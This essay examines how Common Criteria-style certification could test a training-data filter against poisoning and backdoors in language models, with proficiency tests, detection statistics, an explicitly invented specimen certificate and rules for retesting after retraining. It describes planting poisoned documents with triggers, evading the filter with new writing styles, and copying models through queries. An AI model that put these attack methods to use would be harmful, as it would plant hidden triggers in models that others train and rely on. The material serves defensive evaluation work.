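If the laboratory takes away copies of the data and weights, a thief has one more place to steal them from. ICCC's 2026 programme included a talk by a Dutch certification auditor on whether the Common Criteria can show that laboratories' own security measures are sufficient. The evaluator could work on the company's premises instead, but staff might then see which documents were planted. As a reasonable compromise, the company could provide an isolated machine holding the data and weights. The evaluator would bring the planted documents encrypted, erase them after the test, and take away only results and hashes.

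The contract should protect the documents, the weights and the filter's design, but not hide failures. Patel reports no verdicts from the laboratory work, citing laboratories' strict client confidentiality. If laboratories also had to keep results from the evaluation authority, a vendor could withdraw just before failing and start again at another laboratory. The contract should therefore let the laboratory tell the authority about every attempt, including abandoned ones.

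If a developer of very large models refuses to let its weights leave its servers, it could instead admit an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company and uses its systems. An evaluator who only reads internal reports and attends meetings can learn a lot about the developer's routines but can't measure a detection rate. To do a laboratory's work, the evaluator would have to choose which training runs to examine, plant documents in a copy of the data, retrain the model, and report a failure without the developer's approval. An outside auditor who only reviews the developer's internal controls needs much less access, but the resulting opinion covers only those controls.

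Embedded evaluators may also grow reluctant to fail people they work with every day. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, but those who leave would take some of their knowledge of the systems with them.

### Independence from the client

The company chooses and pays its laboratory. Patel adds that a vendor's consultant may limit the scope to the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate. The evaluation authority could weaken both pressures by assigning laboratories and collecting the fee in advance, so that the laboratory earns the same whether the product passes, fails or is withdrawn. A laboratory should also not sell advice on a product it evaluates.

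Random assignment may give the job to a laboratory that knows routers well but has never trained a language model, so the authority would first need a list of laboratories that have shown they can do this work.

### Testing the laboratory

General qualifications are useful but don't show that someone can find a backdoor. A competence framework for Common Criteria evaluators was still in progress in 2026, judging by the title of a talk by Singapore's certification scheme listed in the ICCC programme.

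A proficiency test would be more direct. The authority could train 40 models, put backdoors in 20, and send all 40 to several laboratories without telling them which ones have backdoors. IARPA's TrojAI programme tested detectors in much the same way. A laboratory that finds 18 of the 20 has detected 90 per cent, but with so few models the authority can conclude only that its true detection rate is at least 72 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The authority should also count how many of the 20 clean models the laboratory wrongly flags.

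The results would show how far laboratories agree, but simple agreement can mislead. Suppose two laboratories each flag two models out of 40, and not the same two. They agree on 36 models, or 90 per cent, without having a single finding in common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how many models each laboratory flags. In this case $p_e$ is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If each laboratory had flagged 20 models and the two laboratories had agreed on 34 of the 40, kappa would be 0.7. Even then, both might have missed the same subtle backdoors, so the authority should look at accuracy first.

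A second exercise should test how well laboratories attack. Each would receive the same filter and write its own poisoned documents. Suppose four laboratories report detection rates between 93 and 96 per cent, and a fifth reports 61. The fifth is probably the best laboratory, provided that its documents do plant a backdoor, although in a chemical analysis its result would look like an error. The authority should ask the other four why they missed the weakness.

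Disagreement seems likely because the same poisoning attack could earn anything from 8 to 20 points for attack potential, depending on defensible judgements. Consistency between national authorities is also partly assumed. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)'s rules for certified products that change, lists as an assumption that there is some way to classify changes consistently.

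### From test results to a certificate

For each verdict, the laboratory should keep enough evidence for a sceptical reviewer to reconstruct the test. Patel describes how a new build during an evaluation can invalidate weeks of that evidence. The screening company retrains every month, too often for a six-month evaluation to keep up, so the laboratory has to freeze one month's data, software and weights and test those while the company continues to release new models.

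The frozen model is out of service by the time the certificate is issued. Patel raises two ways of certifying software that changes continuously. A certifier could certify the process that produces the versions and test samples of them, or certify a small stable core and accept changes around it. The first suits the screening company better because its pipeline stays largely the same while the weights change completely. The certificate can cover the pipeline and list each month's model separately once that model has passed a short check.

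The specimen below is invented, as are all its figures. Every bound has 95 per cent confidence.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Collector, filter at its normal setting, training program and query gateway, all version 4.2, with the downloaded language model identified by name and hash |
| Models covered | The September 2026 weights, and later monthly models listed in the public register |
| Poisoning, shared documents | 288 of 300 flagged (96%). True rate at least 93.6% |
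| Poisoning, new documents | 281 of 300 flagged (93.7%). True rate at least 90.8%. Worst of ten styles: 27 of 30 |
| False alarms | 20 of 2,000 harmless documents flagged (1%). True rate at most 1.45% |
| Backdoors after retraining | With 1,000 poisoned documents planted, three retrained models passed 6 to 8% of documents with the trigger. The clean control passed 6% |
| Copying through one account | 78% agreement after 50,000 answers, at most 79.6%. Without copying: 70% |
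| Membership test through the gateway | 12 of 1,000 planted records identified, at most 2%. No false alarms among 3,000 other records |
| Attackers | Up to Enhanced-Basic. A specialist who knew the filter's design searched for six weeks. The easiest successful attack scored 18 and required the secret filter settings |
| Exclusions | More than 1,000 poisoned documents a month, a dishonest publisher of the language model, the cloud provider's security, and copying through several accounts (84% agreement after 100,000 answers) |
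| Attempts | Two. The first failed on new documents in May 2026, and the company then rebuilt the filter |
| Dates | Published attacks considered up to 15 September 2026. Issued 1 November 2026, expires 31 October 2027 |

This product would fail the specimen profile's original copying requirement. The certificate is written on the assumption that the profile's writers have replaced that requirement with a limit for a single account, provided the exclusions include the result for several accounts. Buyers can then see what the company no longer claims.

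Some of the entries are weaker evidence than they appear. Only thirty test documents were in the worst style, enough to support a detection rate of at least 76 per cent for that style. All three retrainings succeeded, but three trials are only enough to show that the defence works more than 37 per cent of the time. The bound on copying accounts for chance in the choice of test documents but not for a more skilful copier.

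The certificate also contains five bounds, two for poisoning and one each for false alarms, copying and membership. If each bound has 95 per cent confidence and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 23 per cent. The authority can accept this and state that the confidence level applies to each bound separately. If it wants 95 per cent confidence in all five together, each bound needs about 99 per cent, and the laboratory has to plant more documents.

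The expiry date should depend on how quickly new attacks appear. Suppose attacks that can defeat the filter appear at random, once every two years on average. The chance that at least one has appeared is 39 per cent after one year and 92 per cent after five. The MindSpore certificates run for five years, which would be far too long for this product under that assumption.

### Which changes require a new test

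After any change, the laboratory should check whether its old sample still represents the product. A one-line change to the filter's setting may affect this more than a large change to the software. The table gives a decision for each likely change.

| Change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining with the same software, settings, types of source and language model | Partial retest | The weights are new, although the process is not |
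| Training that continues from last month's weights | Full re-evaluation | A backdoor could survive from month to month |
| Fine-tuning for one customer on its own documents | Full re-evaluation of that version | The documents bypass the filter and may leak through the answers |
| New websites found by the collector | No action | The tests already assume unknown websites |
| A new licensed archive | Partial retest | The labels may be wrong, and the filter may exclude too many documents of one type |
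| Training on documents that customers submit | Full re-evaluation | Every customer becomes a possible poisoner |
| A new layout for the gateway's web page | No action | The answers stay the same |
| A confidence score or a higher quota at the gateway | Partial retest | Copying and membership tests may become easier |
| A different downloaded language model | Full re-evaluation | Every later model depends on it |
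| A newly published attack | No action if it can't work on this product or clearly scores above the claimed level; otherwise a partial retest | The product is the same, but the attacker is not |

A full re-evaluation can still reuse results that the change does not affect. If a new attack succeeds at a score within the claimed level, the authority should suspend the affected claims until the company has repaired the product and it has passed a new test.

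The monthly retest has to take little staff time. The evaluator could plant 50 new documents in a copy of the month's collection and raise an alarm if the filter misses seven or more. At 20 minutes a document, writing them takes about 17 hours. A filter with a true detection rate of 95 per cent would set off a false alarm in about 1 per cent of months, or 13 per cent of years. If the rate fell to 80 per cent, the evaluator would have a 90 per cent chance of noticing in the first month. If it fell only to 90 per cent, the chance of noticing would be 23 per cent each month and 79 per cent over six months. The evaluator should also test each new model with a few known triggers, because something else may have gone wrong even if the filter is working well.

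Someone also has to work out which results a change affects. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes tagging the parts of a safety argument and expressing each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula, so that software can identify evidence that a change has made invalid. The screening company could tag its copying result with "gateway answers" and "quota", so that adding a confidence score would automatically flag the need for a new copying test. The method depends on complete tags. If nobody had tagged the filter's result with "collector", the software would miss the effect of a change in what the collector gathers.

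### Maintenance under the Common Criteria

CCDB distinguishes three procedures. In maintenance, the authority extends the certificate to a version with minor changes, based mostly on the developer's analysis. In re-evaluation, a laboratory examines a version with major changes and the authority issues a new certificate. In re-assessment, the product is unchanged, but the laboratory updates its vulnerability analysis because attacks have improved.

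The developer starts maintenance by writing an impact analysis report. In it, the developer identifies the certified version, describes each change and goes through the assurance requirements to find the affected evidence. This works reasonably well if an engineer can predict what a change will do, but nobody can predict from a description of new training documents whether the model trained on them will contain a backdoor.

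In CCDB's examples, a change to the source code at EAL1 counts as minor because it does not affect the assurance documents, although the developer is still expected to test it. By analogy, the screening company could describe every monthly retraining as minor, since the design description and manual stay the same. But the general definition suggests that retraining is major, because a major change is one that affects assurance enough to justify independent work by an evaluator.

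The European Commission (2025) adopted a stricter definition of a major change when it amended the EU scheme in December. It covers any change that may adversely affect the assurance the certificate expresses, and such a change should lead to re-evaluation. Read literally, this would require re-evaluation after every retraining, because any retraining may have that effect. The screening company would be permanently under re-evaluation by the European definition, but never tested under the lenient reading of CCDB's examples. A protection profile should resolve this by prescribing the short monthly test.

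The February 2024 version of the international rules, translated into Japanese as CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), closes part of the gap. It treats a series of minor changes as a major one because their effects can accumulate, so twelve retrainings could not all count as minor. It also lets developers apply for maintenance until the original certificate expires, while the 2021 version generally limited this to two years.

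CCDB states that maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since certification. Only re-evaluation or re-assessment can provide that assurance. Under the international rules, re-assessment begins when the certificate holder requests it, and the original evaluation laboratory carries it out. That laboratory knows the product but may be slow to see what it missed the first time. It must also keep to the threats in the original security target, so it could not add model copying through queries if the target had left that out.

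Failing a re-assessment has surprisingly mild consequences. If the sponsor publishes the report, the certificate remains valid and the authority publishes the lower level the product reached. If the sponsor keeps the report private, the authority moves the certificate to an archive. Under the European Commission's amendment, which is clearer for buyers, the certification body should withdraw the certificate after a failed re-assessment and may issue another with a different scope. The screening company's new certificate might, for example, cover its claims about access but not the one about poisoning.

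### Patches, vulnerabilities and monitoring

Re-evaluation is too slow for an urgent repair, so ISO/IEC (2023) published TS 9569, a patch-management extension to the Common Criteria. It requires the laboratory to examine the original product and the manufacturer's processes for producing later versions, but not to test the final, patched product. For the screening company, the laboratory would examine the retraining procedure once and trust it to produce sound models.

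That is a sensible way to handle the gateway's software, where good review and testing catch most mistakes. It is much weaker for the model, because the company can follow its procedure perfectly while using poisoned documents. TS 9569 would therefore work best alongside the monthly test. According to the Swedish standards institute SIS (2024), the document does not specify how a certification scheme should put its options into practice, but some bodies are trying it. The Swedish firm Combitech (2025) added it to its certification rules in December as a recommended source of patch-management requirements, and ICCC's 2026 programme included a talk by a German certifier and the head of the laboratory secuvera on practical experience with it.

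The EU scheme concentrates on what happens after somebody finds a weakness. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) has separate articles on vulnerability management procedures, impact analysis, remediation, disclosure and the suspension of certificates. These steps fit a poisoning attack fairly well once the company accepts that it has a vulnerability. Deciding when it has one is difficult, because a single missed document does not prove that a vulnerability exists. The profile could apply the threshold it uses for a successful attack, which is met when a writing style pushes the detection rate below 90 per cent, and add a confidence level.

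National authorities are also looking at monitoring. ICCC's 2026 programme lists a talk on post-certification monitoring in Canada, and ICCC (2025) had one from Italy's cybersecurity agency on certificate monitoring as a service. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a more automated approach called CABCA, in which software takes measurements continuously or at set intervals, compares them with thresholds and updates a system's conformity status. CABCA could show within hours that the screening company's filter had stopped flagging documents, but it would not reveal the damaged filter that still flags 10,000 harmless documents a month unless someone kept planting poisoned ones to test it.

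### When the product drifts away from its certificate

Patel sorts failures in Common Criteria evaluation into nine classes and traces seven of them to decisions the product team could have made differently. The other two, limited vulnerability analysis and drift after certification, come from the evaluation model. The review is evidence that drift happens, but it doesn't establish how common it is.

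A product can drift from its certified state in two ways. When the vendor releases a security patch, customers must choose between the certified version, which has a known flaw, and the patched version, which has no certificate. An administrator can also change a setting, perhaps to accommodate an old device, and never change it back. The certificate looks the same afterwards, and according to Patel, nobody is responsible for monitoring these changes.

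Customers who wait for a certified patch are more exposed than before because attackers have become faster. ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), the abstract of a talk by two officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency, describes attackers using AI to compare a vulnerable program with its patched version within minutes and find new weaknesses. The screening company should be allowed to install an urgent repair at once, while the public register marks the product as "changed, retest pending" until a deadline, such as 30 days.

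The screening company runs the only copy of its service, so customers can neither change its settings nor inspect them. Patel's most useful remedy is a command that makes a product report whether it is in its certified configuration. The gateway could similarly return the model's version number with each answer, which customers could look up in the register.

The company reports that number itself, but a laboratory can check it with a small test. It could send 200 ordinary documents from an unremarkable customer account and compare the answers with those of the registered weights. If another model is running and gives a different answer on 2 per cent of documents, the chance of seeing at least one difference is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, about 98 per cent.

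Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena, in *Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes*, criticise existing re-certification methods for relying on a fixed model of the system, which leads to poor decisions about what to test again. The table of changes above could have the same problem, because it lists only the changes that seem likely now, and the company may make one that fits none of the rows. The safest default in that case is a partial retest.

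### Does a certificate do more harm than good?

Critics can object that a certificate reflects past attacks but makes buyers feel safe against current ones. The history of the Common Criteria offers many examples, including the ROCA weakness in chips evaluated at high levels. Patel adds that the word "certified" conceals how uneven the testing was, because evaluators test most thoroughly where testing is easiest. The danger of false security is probably greater for learned models, because a newly published writing style can defeat a filter overnight even if the product stays the same.

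False confidence can also lead people to drop other checks. A law firm that used to have a clerk read a sample of the documents its filter passed may stop once the filter has a certificate. If the clerk would have caught more than the certified filter does, the firm is worse off than before.

The usual reply is that a narrow, dated claim is still informative. A buyer who knows that the filter catches at least 90.8 per cent of newly written poison can work out that, on average, up to about 92 of an outsider's 1,000 poisoned documents would reach training if they resemble the tested ones. The buyer can then ask what effect those documents would have. Without a certificate, the buyer has only the vendor's advertising, which goes out of date just as quickly and doesn't list its exclusions.

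This reply is right about buyers who read the certificate, but Patel doubts that purchasing departments would read a more detailed one. Among the screening company's 300 customers, a large insurer may have someone who understands the figures, while a small law firm will probably look only for the word "certified". The insurer's questions can still help the law firm because both use the same filter, but only if the insurer cares about the same risks.

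The objection is therefore strongest against certificates that last for years and give the public only a one-word verdict. It is much weaker when a certificate expires within a year, lists failures and exclusions on the first page, and the authority withdraws any claim that a new attack defeats. An authority that can't enforce those conditions would do better to publish the laboratory's test report without calling it a certificate.
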